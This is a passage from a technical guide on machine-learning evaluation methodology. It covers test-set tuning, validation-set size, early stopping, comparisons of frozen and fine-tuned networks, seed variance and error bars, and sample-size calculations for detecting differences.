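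They then repeated the search on some of the datasets and scored every candidate on both validation and test data to compare the two ways of choosing. On 79 classification datasets, choosing on test data instead of validation data raised the test score by an average of 0.27 points. They had predicted a gain of up to 1.30 points from the formula σ√(2 ln K), where σ is the standard error of one score and K is the number of candidates. The formula overestimates the gain even for independent scores, and they had assumed 40 candidates when the median search reached only 16. Correcting for both lowers the prediction to about 0.85 points. The candidates were all scored on the same test items, which probably explains much of the remaining gap. The two figures also measure slightly different things, because the predicted gain is over an average candidate and the measured gain is over the candidate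 chosen on validation data.

The effect was very uneven across datasets. Both rules gave the same score on two-thirds of them, but on one the scores differed by 3.25 points. Choosing on the test set raised the program's share of wins from 32.7% to 37.5% of 104 datasets, a gain of only five datasets. When Zhang and Zhao also corrected the time limit, the program's share of wins on a set of 143 datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. They attribute most of that drop to unequal computing time.

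### One set for both stopping and reporting

Comparisons of frozen and unfrozen language models have had the same problem. Many use GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks with secret test labels and limits on how often anyone can submit predictions, so researchers often report scores on the public validation data instead. *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that several papers claiming that frozen methods matched full fine-tuning had also used this data to decide when to stop training.

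They tested the effect on the sentence-pair task RTE with a pretrained language network called RoBERTa-base. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and three other methods that leave the pretrained weights mostly frozen:

- Adapters are small trained modules inserted into each layer.
- Prefix tuning trains extra vectors that it adds to the input of each layer.
- BitFit trains only the network's offsets.

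Chen and colleagues split the RTE validation data into two halves of nearly 140 examples each. They chose the checkpoint on either the first half or the second, but always reported accuracy on the second. Each run lasted up to 50 epochs and stopped early if the score had not improved for ten epochs. The table shows average accuracy over 20 runs.

| Method | Checkpoint chosen on the other half | Checkpoint chosen on the reported half | Difference |
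|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 79.28 | 79.62 | +0.34 |
| Adapters | 76.55 | 78.42 | +1.87 |
| Prefix tuning | 57.84 | 67.19 | +9.35 |
| LoRA | 75.11 | 77.70 | +2.59 |
| BitFit | 66.76 | 68.20 | +1.44 |

Using one half for both purposes helped every frozen method more than it helped full fine-tuning, and it cut LoRA's deficit from 4.2 points to 1.9. The same pattern held when checkpoints were chosen by validation loss. Full fine-tuning gained nothing, and the frozen methods gained 0.5 to 8.6 points.

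If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error is about 2.8 points for prefix tuning's gain, 1.3 for LoRA's and 4.2 for BitFit's, so only prefix tuning's gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. Part of that gain may come from longer training, because a run that seems to have stalled on one half of the data stops after ten epochs but might continue if the researcher were watching the other half.

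The criticism also doesn't apply to every method. According to Chen and colleagues, the original LoRA and BitFit papers kept validation and test data separate, and the problem was in papers on adapters and prompt-based methods such as prefix tuning.

They then repeated the comparison on 12 tasks. They held out 10% of each training set for validation and used the public validation data only for testing. They chose each method's learning rate from the same eight values between 0.000001 and 0.01. They ran 20 seeds on the small and medium tasks and 10 on the large ones.

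| Training examples | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | Prefix tuning | LoRA | BitFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 (3 tasks) | 62.7 | 69.0 | 53.5 | 70.6 | 67.1 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 (5 tasks) | 79.8 | 79.4 | 74.8 | 77.9 | 79.0 |
| Over 10,000 (4 tasks) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 90.1 |

With the data separated, full fine-tuning led on the large tasks and narrowly on the medium ones, but adapters, LoRA and BitFit did better on the small ones, by enough to put all three ahead in the average over all 12 tasks. The result for small tasks is the least certain. One of the three small tasks gives no information, because four of the five methods scored exactly 63.46% in every run. The validation sets for these tasks also had fewer than 100 examples, so each choice of checkpoint was very noisy.

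### Tuning every model on the test data

The strongest evidence that tuning on test data does little harm comes from Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They compared eight network designs on five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, a small artificial task called MNIST-1D, and the GLUE tasks RTE, MRPC (spotting paraphrases) and CoLA (judging grammar). For each design on each benchmark, they made 30 random splits of the data and trained 30 random configurations on each split, for a total of 36,000 models. They scored every model on both validation and test data, so they could pick one winner by validation score and another by test score from the same 30 networks. The inflation from tuning on test data is the difference between the two winners' test scores.

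| Benchmark | Average inflation, by design | Standard deviation between splits | Designs that moved up when only they were tuned on test data | Designs that moved up when all were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.75 to 2.73 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
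| CoLA | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.97 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

In 35 of the 40 cases, the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between repetitions. When only one design was tuned on test data and the others on validation data, 18 of the 40 designs moved above another in the ranking. When all of them were tuned on test data, only two did, and both had been nearly level with the design they moved above. The best design was the same on every benchmark. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that results tuned on test data can be worth comparing with each other if researchers disclose what they did.

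Their experiment supports this conclusion for the kind of comparison they made, but comparing the inflation with the standard deviation is a lenient test. The standard deviation measures how much single runs vary, and researchers usually report averages, which vary less. Averaging more runs reduces the uncertainty but not the inflation. For RoBERTa-base on RTE, the inflation was 1.26 points and the standard deviation was 1.88. The standard error of the average over 30 repetitions was only 0.34 points, so the inflation was almost four times the standard error.

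Tuning on test data also tended to make the designs look more alike, because weaker ones usually gained slightly more. On RTE, the gap between the best two shrank from 0.54 to 0.23 points. On four of the five benchmarks, gaps shrank by an average of 3% to 9%. The smaller gaps rarely change a ranking, but they matter when a paper claims that a frozen network is as good as an unfrozen one.

The experiment did not compare frozen and unfrozen networks. Fregonara and colleagues trained all the weights in every language model, and their image networks started from random weights. Every design had the same budget of 30 configurations. They used random search, in which earlier scores do not influence later trials, and acknowledge that a search guided by test scores could produce more inflation. They took one pair of scores from each trained network, so they did not test the effect of picking the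 best of 50 checkpoints.

These limits help explain why the two papers reach different conclusions. If inflation is similar for all the models, their ranking stays the same. On RTE, the inflation in Fregonara and colleagues' designs differed by at most 1.6 points, whereas in Chen and colleagues' experiment the gain was 0.34 points for full fine-tuning and 9.35 for prefix tuning. A researcher comparing frozen and unfrozen regimes can't know in advance whether inflation will be similar for both.

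### A procedure with separate validation and test data

The following steps avoid the problem:

1. Divide the data into training, validation and test sets before the first run, and use the same division for both regimes.
2. For each learning rate, train several networks with different seeds. Take each run's best validation score and average these over the seeds.
3. Fix the rate with the highest average, separately for each regime.
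4. Train new networks at that rate with fresh seeds, and keep the checkpoint with the best validation score from each run.
5. Score each of these checkpoints once on the test set, and report the average and its uncertainty.

Averaging in the second step prevents one lucky run from deciding the rate. Suppose three seeds score 76%, 77% and 83% at a rate of 0.0003, and 80%, 80% and 81% at 0.0001. Choosing by the best single run would give 0.0003, but 0.0001 is the better choice because its average is higher (80.3% versus 78.7%).

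Retraining with fresh seeds removes the effect of picking lucky training runs, which a new test set can't do. If ten learning rates are equally good, single runs have a standard deviation of one point, and the researcher averages three seeds for each rate, the best average will be about 0.9 points above the true value. Those three networks are better than usual, so they will probably do well on the test set too, but someone who trains the same regime again should not expect the same accuracy. Rothermel and colleagues appear to have reported the same three runs that they used to choose each rate. Their standard errors were at most 1.4 points and usually well below one, so lucky runs can't explain gaps of ten points or more, but they could matter for the half-point gap on MNIST. The number of fresh seeds needed depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect.

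The last step works only if nobody changes the configuration after seeing the test score. Zhang and Zhao suggest tracing the test data through the search code to count the decisions that depend on it. Lu and colleagues' code had no separate validation set for images, so the test scores were the only held-out scores available for such decisions.

Holding out a validation set also leaves less data for training. Zhang and Zhao addressed this by retraining the chosen model on the training and validation data together before the final test, which raised their program's share of wins on the 104 datasets from 32.7% to 40.4%. A neural network retrained this way has no validation data left for choosing a checkpoint. The researcher would have to fix the number of steps in advance for both the frozen and unfrozen networks, for example at the average stopping point of the earlier runs.

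### Small or mismatched validation sets

With a small validation set, the procedure is still unbiased but often picks the wrong configuration. If two configurations disagree on 10% of n items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(0.1/n), which is 5.3 points for 36 items, 1 point for 1,000 and 0.5 points for 4,000. Telling apart two learning rates whose scores differ by one point therefore takes thousands of items.

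*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with rewards for good answers, reports that its developers chose checkpoints by their scores on 36 questions. When they tested the best checkpoints again on 500 questions, the scores were 7 to 11 points lower. The developers had based their choices on differences between neighboring checkpoints that were smaller than the noise.

More tuning does not help if the validation set can't distinguish the candidates. Liu and Wang found that random search for RoBERTa's settings on RTE raised validation accuracy from 79.8% to 80.4% compared with the recommended grid, but lowered test accuracy from 73.9% to 73.5%. Narrowing the search ranges helped in some cases, but on certain tasks the search still overfitted the validation data when it covered only the learning rate and batch size. In about 10% of the cases analyzed in *Overtuning in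 Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), the selected configuration generalized worse than the default or the first configuration tried. The losses were usually mild, and the risk was greatest with little data. A regime with more settings to tune gives a search more chances to make this mistake, so a larger tuning budget is not always an advantage.

A larger validation set can modestly improve the test accuracy of the chosen checkpoint. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, chose checkpoints from 60 runs fine-tuning language models on mathematics. When they chose by validation accuracy and increased the validation set from 32 examples to just over 300, test accuracy rose by 0.32 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.56). On 12 runs with commonsense questions, an increase from 32 to 1,024 examples added 0.87 points.

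A larger validation set does not help if its data come from a different distribution than the test data. When Kumar and colleagues chose settings on their shifted test data instead of ordinary validation data, full fine-tuning gained 2.0 points on average and linear probing gained 0.9. Choosing settings on ordinary validation data may therefore have disadvantaged the unfrozen networks more than the frozen ones.

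Some of that gain may just be inflation, because the same shifted data was used for both choosing and scoring. Fregonara and colleagues' results are ambiguous in the same way. They scored their chosen CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of 2,000 similar images. Networks chosen on validation data averaged 86.16% and networks chosen on the original test data averaged 86.12%, so the advantage from tuning on the test set disappeared. Choosing directly on CIFAR-10.1 gave 86.55%. The extra 0.4 points could mean that different settings work better on the new images, or only that the chosen networks happened to score well on those 2,000 images.

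The right validation data depends on the claim. To show that a regime works in hospitals it has not seen, a researcher can train on some hospitals, validate on a different one and test on another. Validating on data from the training hospitals instead shows which regime performs better when tuning does not account for the shift to a new hospital. Either design is legitimate as long as both regimes use the same one.

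### Checkpoints, patience and noisy curves

Early stopping adds three hyperparameters, and each can favor one regime:

- The checkpoint interval is the number of steps between validation scores.
- Patience is the number of checks without improvement after which training ends.
- The step limit is the point at which training ends in any case.

Early stopping with a fixed patience can end training too soon for a regime that learns slowly. With a patience of ten epochs, a frozen network that makes no progress for 12 epochs will stop training before it starts to improve, although the same patience may be ample for an unfrozen network. The concern is realistic because full fine-tuning converged faster than the frozen methods on all three tasks for which Chen and colleagues plotted validation loss, taking under 100 steps on the smallest.

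Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared stopping by patience with running every epoch and choosing a checkpoint afterwards, using small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a larger network on two image datasets. When they ran every epoch, choosing by the measure they cared about, such as accuracy, often worked as well as or better than choosing by validation loss. When the same score also controlled patience, choosing by accuracy could end further from the best result, possibly because accuracy can stay flat for several epochs while the loss is still falling. No criterion was best in every case. If the compute is available, running both regimes to a fixed limit and choosing afterwards avoids the risk that patience adds.

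The last checkpoint is sometimes as good as one chosen on validation data. Although the best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points in Chang and colleagues' original set of 75 runs, on the mathematics runs the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy beat the last one by only 0.01 points on new data, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Choosing by validation loss was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. These runs lasted only 249 to 756 steps. Longer training could cause more overfitting, which would make early stopping more useful.

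The checkpoint interval determines how many scores the researcher can choose from. Suppose a network has stopped improving and its scores vary independently around a constant level. If the researcher reports the best score, it will be too high on average by the number of points shown in the table.

| Number of checkpoints | Standard deviation of 0.5 points | Standard deviation of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
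| 5 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 80 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

With 20 checkpoints each, the regime with the noisier curve gains a false advantage of 1.9 points. A regime that trains four times as long, with the same interval between checkpoints, gains 0.3 to 0.8 points from the extra checkpoints alone. Real checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the actual figures would be smaller. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on separate test data removes the false advantage. It preserves any real differences between checkpoints, as it should, because early stopping is meant to find a truly better network.

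Averaging the weights of several checkpoints from a run also reduces the noise. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) found that the scores of single checkpoints fluctuated wildly, while those of averaged weights formed smooth curves and were more reliable for early stopping. Averaging can also move the best stopping point. On a version of CIFAR-10 with about 40% wrong labels, single networks did best after about five epochs. When Ranjan and colleagues averaged each run's weights and then combined the predictions of eight runs, the best point was around epoch 60. A researcher who averages weights for one regime should therefore do so for the other, and choose the stopping point from the averaged networks.

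### Whether the frozen network had finished training

The step limit may have affected Rothermel and colleagues' correction of the frozen GPT-2 result. On CIFAR-10 they stopped every run after 400,000 steps, or 80 passes through the 40,000 training images at their batch size of eight. The frozen pretrained network reached its best average test accuracy at 380,000 steps, so close to the limit that it may still have been improving.

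The table gives the same figures for all four tasks. It also shows how much the unfrozen pretrained network outperformed the frozen one, both at the checkpoints chosen on validation data and at the step limit.

| Task | Best step for the frozen network | Step limit | Lead at chosen checkpoints | Lead at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 190,000 | 300,000 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| MNIST | 240,000 | 400,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
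| CIFAR-10 | 380,000 | 400,000 | 11.4 | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-10 LRA | 240,000 | 300,000 | 13.1 | 13.6 |

The choice of checkpoint barely changed any of the leads, so early stopping did not produce the result. The frozen network peaked well before the limit on three tasks, but it is doubtful whether it did on CIFAR-10.

The late peak is some evidence that the frozen network had not converged, but not strong evidence, because a level curve that fluctuates can also peak late by chance. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.3% at its chosen checkpoints and 65.5% at the limit, so the curve was fluctuating by around 0.8 percentage points. If it had been level for the last 200,000 steps, its highest point would have fallen in the final 20,000 about one time in ten, or one time in five if it had been level for only the last 100,000.

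More training would probably not have changed which network did better on CIFAR-10, but it might have narrowed the 11.4-point gap. At the training limit, the frozen network classified 67.8% of its training images correctly, while the unfrozen one scored 77.1% on images it had never seen. To catch up, the frozen network would have needed to raise its training accuracy by at least nine points, even if it then did equally well on new images.

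The limit can also influence the choice of learning rate. A low rate needs more steps, so a short limit favors higher rates, and the best frozen rate at 400,000 steps might not be the best at 800,000. Fregonara and colleagues' limit also seems to have been too low, since the winning configurations clustered at the maximum of 141,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and ten epochs on the language tasks. They argue that longer training would help both of their selection rules equally. That is reasonable when both rules choose from the same networks, but frozen and unfrozen networks learn at different speeds, so a longer limit could help one much more than the other.

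To check whether the training limit is long enough, researchers can double it for both the frozen and unfrozen networks, at each one's best learning rate and the next lower rate. If the average validation score rises by less than a threshold chosen beforehand, the original limit was long enough. If the learning rate falls to zero on a schedule, they have to restart training with a longer schedule, because the validation curve flattens as the rate approaches zero even if the network could still improve.

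## What a mean and standard error over three seeds can and cannot show

After choosing a learning rate for each regime, a researcher trains the network under each regime with several seeds and reports the average score, usually followed by "±" and a second number. Rothermel and colleagues used three seeds, as many fine-tuning papers do. Three runs per regime can establish a large difference between regimes but provide little evidence about a small one. The number after the "±" often makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

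### One set of scores, several error bars

If three runs score 76%, 78% and 80%, their mean is 78%. The standard deviation measures how far single runs typically lie from the mean. We calculate it by squaring each score's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing by the number of runs minus one and taking the square root, which gives √((4 + 0 + 4) / 2) = 2 percentage points.

The standard error measures how far the mean of three runs typically lies from the true mean, which is the average over all possible seeds. It equals the standard deviation divided by √3, which here is 1.15 points. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true mean in 95% of experiments. With three runs, the interval extends 4.30 standard errors, or 4.97 points, on each side of the measured mean.

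| Meaning of "±" | Printed result |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 78.0 ± 2.0 |
| Standard deviation, dividing by three instead of two | 78.0 ± 1.6 |
| Standard error | 78.0 ± 1.2 |
| 95% confidence interval | 78.0 ± 5.0 |

If a paper doesn't label its "±" values, a reader can't tell whether they are standard deviations or standard errors, and the conclusion can depend on which they are. Suppose a frozen network scores 75 ± 1 and an unfrozen one 78 ± 1, with three runs each. If the "± 1" is a standard deviation, the 95% interval for the difference is 3 ± 2.3, and the unfrozen network is ahead. If it is a standard error, the interval is 3 ± 3.9, and the comparison is undecided.

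A paper can also mislabel its measure of spread. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. They report a "variance" for each task, but their formula takes a square root, so the values are standard deviations. For one version of RTE they give 18.22. A reader who trusted the label would take the square root of that number and conclude that runs typically differed from the mean by 4.3 points instead of 18.

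Under a conference checklist reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), authors should state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, how they calculated it and which source of variation it covers. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by printing the formula and the score of every run. Three of its LoRA runs answered 52.2%, 52.2% and 52.0% of a set of trivia questions correctly. A reader can calculate any of the four error bars from the individual scores.

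### How often three runs capture the true mean

If scores follow a normal distribution, the interval from c standard errors below the mean of three runs to c above it contains the true mean with probability

c / √(c² + 2)

| Interval | Coverage with three runs | Coverage with very many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ± 1 standard error | 58% | 68% |
| Mean ± 1.96 standard errors | 81% | 95% |
| Mean ± 4.30 standard errors | 95% | over 99.99% |

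The usual 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, misses the true mean almost one time in five when it is computed from three seeds. The factor 1.96 is correct only when the standard error is known exactly, and three scores give only a rough estimate of it. The probability that their standard deviation is less than r times the true one is 1 − e^(−r²), which is 22% for r = 0.5. In a table with 16 entries, three or four would typically have error bars less than half as long as they should be.

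*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on training networks by reward, gives the formula for this kind of interval. It warns that scores in its field are often far from normally distributed and says the bootstrap is often more robust.

With only three runs, the simplest version of the bootstrap doesn't help. It draws three scores at random with repeats allowed, so one draw in 27, or 3.7%, is the lowest score three times. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it runs from the lowest score to the highest. For any symmetric distribution, all three runs fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so this "95%" interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

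Counting wins has the same limit. If two regimes are equally good and a researcher compares them on each of three seeds, one of them will win all three a quarter of the time.

### The GPT-2 results with 95% intervals

Rothermel and colleagues do label their error bars, as standard errors. To compare two of their networks, Welch's method first combines the two standard errors. On ListOps, the unfrozen random network scored 57.6 ± 0.8 and the unfrozen pretrained one 56.3 ± 0.9, so the standard error of the difference is

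√(0.8² + 0.9²) = 1.20

The method then multiplies this by a number that depends on how many runs there are and how similar the two standard errors are. With three runs each, the multiplier ranges from 2.78, when the standard errors are equal, to 4.30, when one is much larger than the other. Here it is 2.79, which gives a difference of 1.3 ± 3.4. The network trained from scratch could be anywhere from 2.1 points worse to 4.7 points better. Three runs each therefore establish neither a difference nor a match, although Rothermel and colleagues describe the two networks as matching.

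The next table gives the same calculation for all four tasks. Positive numbers mean that the unfrozen pretrained network scored higher.

| Task | Lead over frozen pretrained | Lead over unfrozen random |
|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 10.2 ± 3.5 | −1.3 ± 3.4 |
| MNIST | 0.5 ± 0.4 | 0.3 ± 0.2 at most |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.4 ± 0.4 | −0.1 ± 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 LRA | 13.1 ± 5.7 | 5.8 ± 2.6 |

The main finding, that freezing lowered accuracy, easily holds on three of the tasks. The benefit of pretraining for unfrozen networks on CIFAR-10 LRA also easily holds. The tie on CIFAR-10 has much better support than the one on ListOps, because the CIFAR-10 interval excludes differences larger than about 0.8 points. Whether accuracies that close count as practically equal depends on the equivalence margin.

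The MNIST results are harder to judge because of rounding. Four of the 16 entries in the original table, three of them on MNIST, end in "± 0.0", which means a standard error below 0.05 points, not zero. For the effect of freezing on MNIST, the rounded figures allow a margin anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.65 points, so it is unclear whether three runs establish the 0.5-point gap. The frozen pretrained network scores 0.2 points below training from scratch, but the margin on that difference is about 0.4, so three runs don't settle whether the deficit is real. A second decimal place would have made both comparisons easier to judge.

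The remaining "± 0.0" belongs to the frozen pretrained 12-layer network on CIFAR-10. Its three scores had a standard deviation of less than nine images out of 10,000. A six-layer version of the same network scored 65.2 ± 0.5, with a standard error at least nine times as large. If the two networks varied equally, a ratio this extreme would occur about one time in 40. But Rothermel and colleagues list 12 such pairs, so the chance of at least one ratio this extreme was about one in four. The "± 0.0" is weak evidence that the 12-layer network is unusually stable.

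### What more seeds leave out

With 100 seeds, Rothermel and colleagues would have measured each network's average very precisely, but only for one split of the data, one test set and one search over learning rates.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these sources of variation on five tasks, including CIFAR-10 and RTE. For each source, they trained each network 200 times, changing only that source. Redrawing the training and test data produced the most variance. Changing the starting weights usually produced less than half as much, about as much as changing the order of the examples.

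They also repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times for each of three search methods, with up to 200 trials per search. On average, randomness in the search contributed as much variance as the starting weights. Repeating only the final training with new seeds does not measure this variance or the larger variance from the data.

More seeds cannot make up for this, because runs that share a data split and a search result have correlated errors. If one run's score has variance V and any two runs have correlation ρ, the mean of k runs has variance

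V/k + ρV × (k − 1)/k

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. With ρ = 0.5, the mean of three runs is only as precise as the mean of 1.5 independent repetitions of the whole experiment, and adding runs can never make it more precise than the mean of two. Bouthillier and colleagues found a similar limit in practice when they varied only the starting weights, where even 100 runs were no more precise than about two full repetitions. When they varied everything except the search, the runs were as precise as between two and 100 repetitions, depending on the task.

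Repeating the search as well would be better still, but 100 full repetitions took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for one search followed by 100 runs. Drawing a new data split for each seed, and using the same splits for both regimes, is also an improvement and takes much less computing time.

The test set also adds uncertainty. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, point out that when all runs share one test set, the spread between runs describes performance only on those items. If the items suit one regime, the spread doesn't reveal that advantage and more runs don't reduce it.

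*When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake detection, adds two variances, one from resampling the test data and one from the seeds. The unfrozen random network's 77.8% on CIFAR-10 has a standard error of 0.2 points from its seeds and about 0.42 from its 10,000 test images. Combining them the same way gives √(0.42² + 0.2²), or about 0.46 points, as the uncertainty about the network's accuracy on new images of the same kind. This uncertainty affects comparisons between regimes less.

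Error bars also don't account for the bias from reporting the same runs used to choose the learning rate. With ten equally good rates, a nominal 95% interval around the best average contains the true mean only 78% of the time (0.975¹⁰), even with many seeds, because adding seeds shrinks the bias and the error bar at the same rate.

Networks trained with different seeds can get similar scores while answering individual questions differently. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Zhou and colleagues found a standard deviation of only 0.24 points between seeds, but two runs gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average. The scores stayed close because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

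### When some runs fail

A mean is a poor summary when most runs succeed and a few fail completely. The classic example is BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned its large version 2,100 times on four tasks, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer, which holds 0.0006% of the network's parameters.

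On the three smaller tasks, some runs scored about as well as a program that always gives the most common answer. On RTE and the paraphrase task MRPC, the scores formed two separate groups. The standard deviation was 6.9 points on RTE, but only 0.28 on the largest task. The best of 625 runs on MRPC scored 91.4, so reporting only the best seed would put the older network ahead of the newer RoBERTa and ALBERT, which have published scores of 90.9.

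Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, traced the failures to the training procedure rather than to small datasets, which had seemed to be the cause. In failed runs, the gradients in the lower layers became tiny early on, so those layers hardly learned. When they cut three datasets to 1,000 examples but kept the original number of training steps, only one run failed. The usual recipe trained for just three epochs and omitted bias correction, a part of Adam that cuts its first step to about a third. They restored bias correction and trained for 20 epochs, with 25 seeds per task.

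| Task | Usual recipe: mean | Standard deviation | Best run | Revised recipe: mean | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 | 71.1 |
| MRPC | 84.0 | 3.9 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 0.8 | 91.7 |
| CoLA | 45.6 | 25.6 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 | 65.3 |

On CoLA, a grammar task, the revised recipe raised the mean by 16.5 points but the best score by only 0.7, so it mostly made good results more reliable. The RTE row also shows that the standard deviation can be small because many runs failed in the same way. The mean under the usual recipe was 50.9%, while always giving the most common answer scores 53%, so many of those runs must have failed.

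If two of three runs score the same and the third fails, scoring d points lower, the mean drops by d/3 and the standard error becomes d/3.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used LoRA to teach a language model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek, and trained one configuration with three seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, which most papers would report as a mean and standard error of 73.8 ± 2.5. No run scored within two points of that mean, although the summary suggests runs scattered around it. The low run left out the requested final answer line on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

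The 7.7-point gap was larger than every effect of data or training recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured. Three scores are also too few to estimate the true spread precisely. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to about 28 points. But all three runs reasoned almost entirely in Greek, which was the behavior the training was meant to produce.

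A failed run can also reverse a comparison. Suppose three frozen runs score 76, 77 and 78, and three unfrozen runs score 80, 81 and 53. The frozen regime has the higher mean (77 versus 71.3), but the unfrozen regime has the higher median (80 versus 77). The failure matters to someone who can train only once, but someone who can spot a failed run on validation data and start again would probably do better with the unfrozen regime. A paper can serve both readers by reporting the number of failures and the average of the successful runs, as long as it defines failure beforehand and applies the same definition to both regimes.

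Three runs are too few to estimate how often training fails. Even if all three succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 63%, because at that rate three runs would still all succeed 5% of the time. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained a language model from scratch with eight seeds, and three of the runs failed. Ten of the 56 ways to pick three of those eight runs include no failure. The paper lists all eight runs and separates them by quality alone, before calculating the properties it set out to study.

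Showing every run makes such cases visible. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) overlays individual seed values on its plots because they show a shape that a box plot hides. Dots for three runs take up no more room than an error bar.

Zhou and colleagues report a mean of 69.6% and a standard deviation of 18.2 for RTE. Three runs at 84.5% and two at 47.3%, the score for always giving the rarer answer, would produce those figures. Two failed runs are therefore a likely explanation, but a reader can't confirm it without the individual scores.

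The evidence is mixed on whether larger models avoid this problem. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models pretrained with different seeds become more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never do. That result concerns pretraining, and the Greek model shows that fine-tuning a large network can still go wrong. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents try to improve a language model with four billion parameters. Most standard deviations over three training seeds were between one and three points, but one reached 6.9.

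### When a few seeds are enough

The best argument for using only a few seeds is that they are enough to detect large effects. If two regimes have three runs each and the same standard deviation, the 95% margin of error for their difference is about 2.3 times that standard deviation. With a standard deviation of one point, three seeds per regime are plenty to detect a ten-point gap but too few to detect a one-point gap.

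The same three-seed runs can separate two models on one metric but not on another. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several small language models with three seeds each. Llama-3.2-3B predicted the reference answers better than Qwen2.5-3B with every seed, by 0.042 bits per byte (95% interval 0.039 to 0.046). But when the models wrote their own answers, the overlap with the references was 30.51 for Llama and 30.61 for Qwen, too close to rank them.

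The other argument for using few seeds is limited compute. Kirouane and Petrocheilos lacked the resources to run the additional seeds they needed to test their smaller effects. When each run takes a lot of compute, adding a seed also leaves less for finding a good learning rate, which may matter more.

Researchers with only a few seeds per configuration can better estimate the spread between seeds by pooling runs across configurations. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five design changes to a small language model in 16 combinations, with two seeds each. Two runs give almost no information about the spread of one combination, so Sengupta assumed that all combinations vary equally and estimated a single spread from all the runs. The resulting margin was 0.0043 units of loss. The most helpful change lowered the loss by 0.096 with one seed and 0.100 with the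 other, both more than 20 times the margin.

Pooling the four networks on ListOps in the same way would narrow the margin for the undecided comparison from 3.4 points to 2.1, which is still larger than the difference of 1.3. Pooling also assumes that the networks' scores vary equally across seeds, which is doubtful on ListOps because the unfrozen networks' standard errors are about three times as large as the frozen networks'.

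When the differences between models are small, the best model may change from seed to seed. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four similar versions of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another network's internal numbers into simpler features, with three seeds each. On nine of the 34 quality measures, a different version scored best under each seed. A researcher who ran only one seed would have seen a clear winner on each of those measures, with no sign that the result depended on the seed.

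## How many runs are needed to show a difference or an equivalence

Before starting the final runs, a researcher can estimate how many seeds each regime needs. The number depends on how much scores vary between runs, how small a difference matters, and whether the aim is to show that one regime is better or that the two are practically equal.

### Detecting a difference

Suppose each regime has n runs, single runs have a standard deviation of s, and the true difference between the regimes is D. The measured difference then has a standard error of s√(2/n). A test at the 5% level, which wrongly finds a difference between equal regimes 5% of the time, declares a difference when the measured one exceeds 1.96 standard errors. In one experiment out of five, the measured difference falls at least 0.84 standard errors short of the true one. To detect the difference in the other four, which statisticians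 call 80% power, D must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s² / D²

or about 15.7 × s²/D² runs per regime. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a 5-point gain needs 16 runs per regime and a 2-point gain needs about 99.

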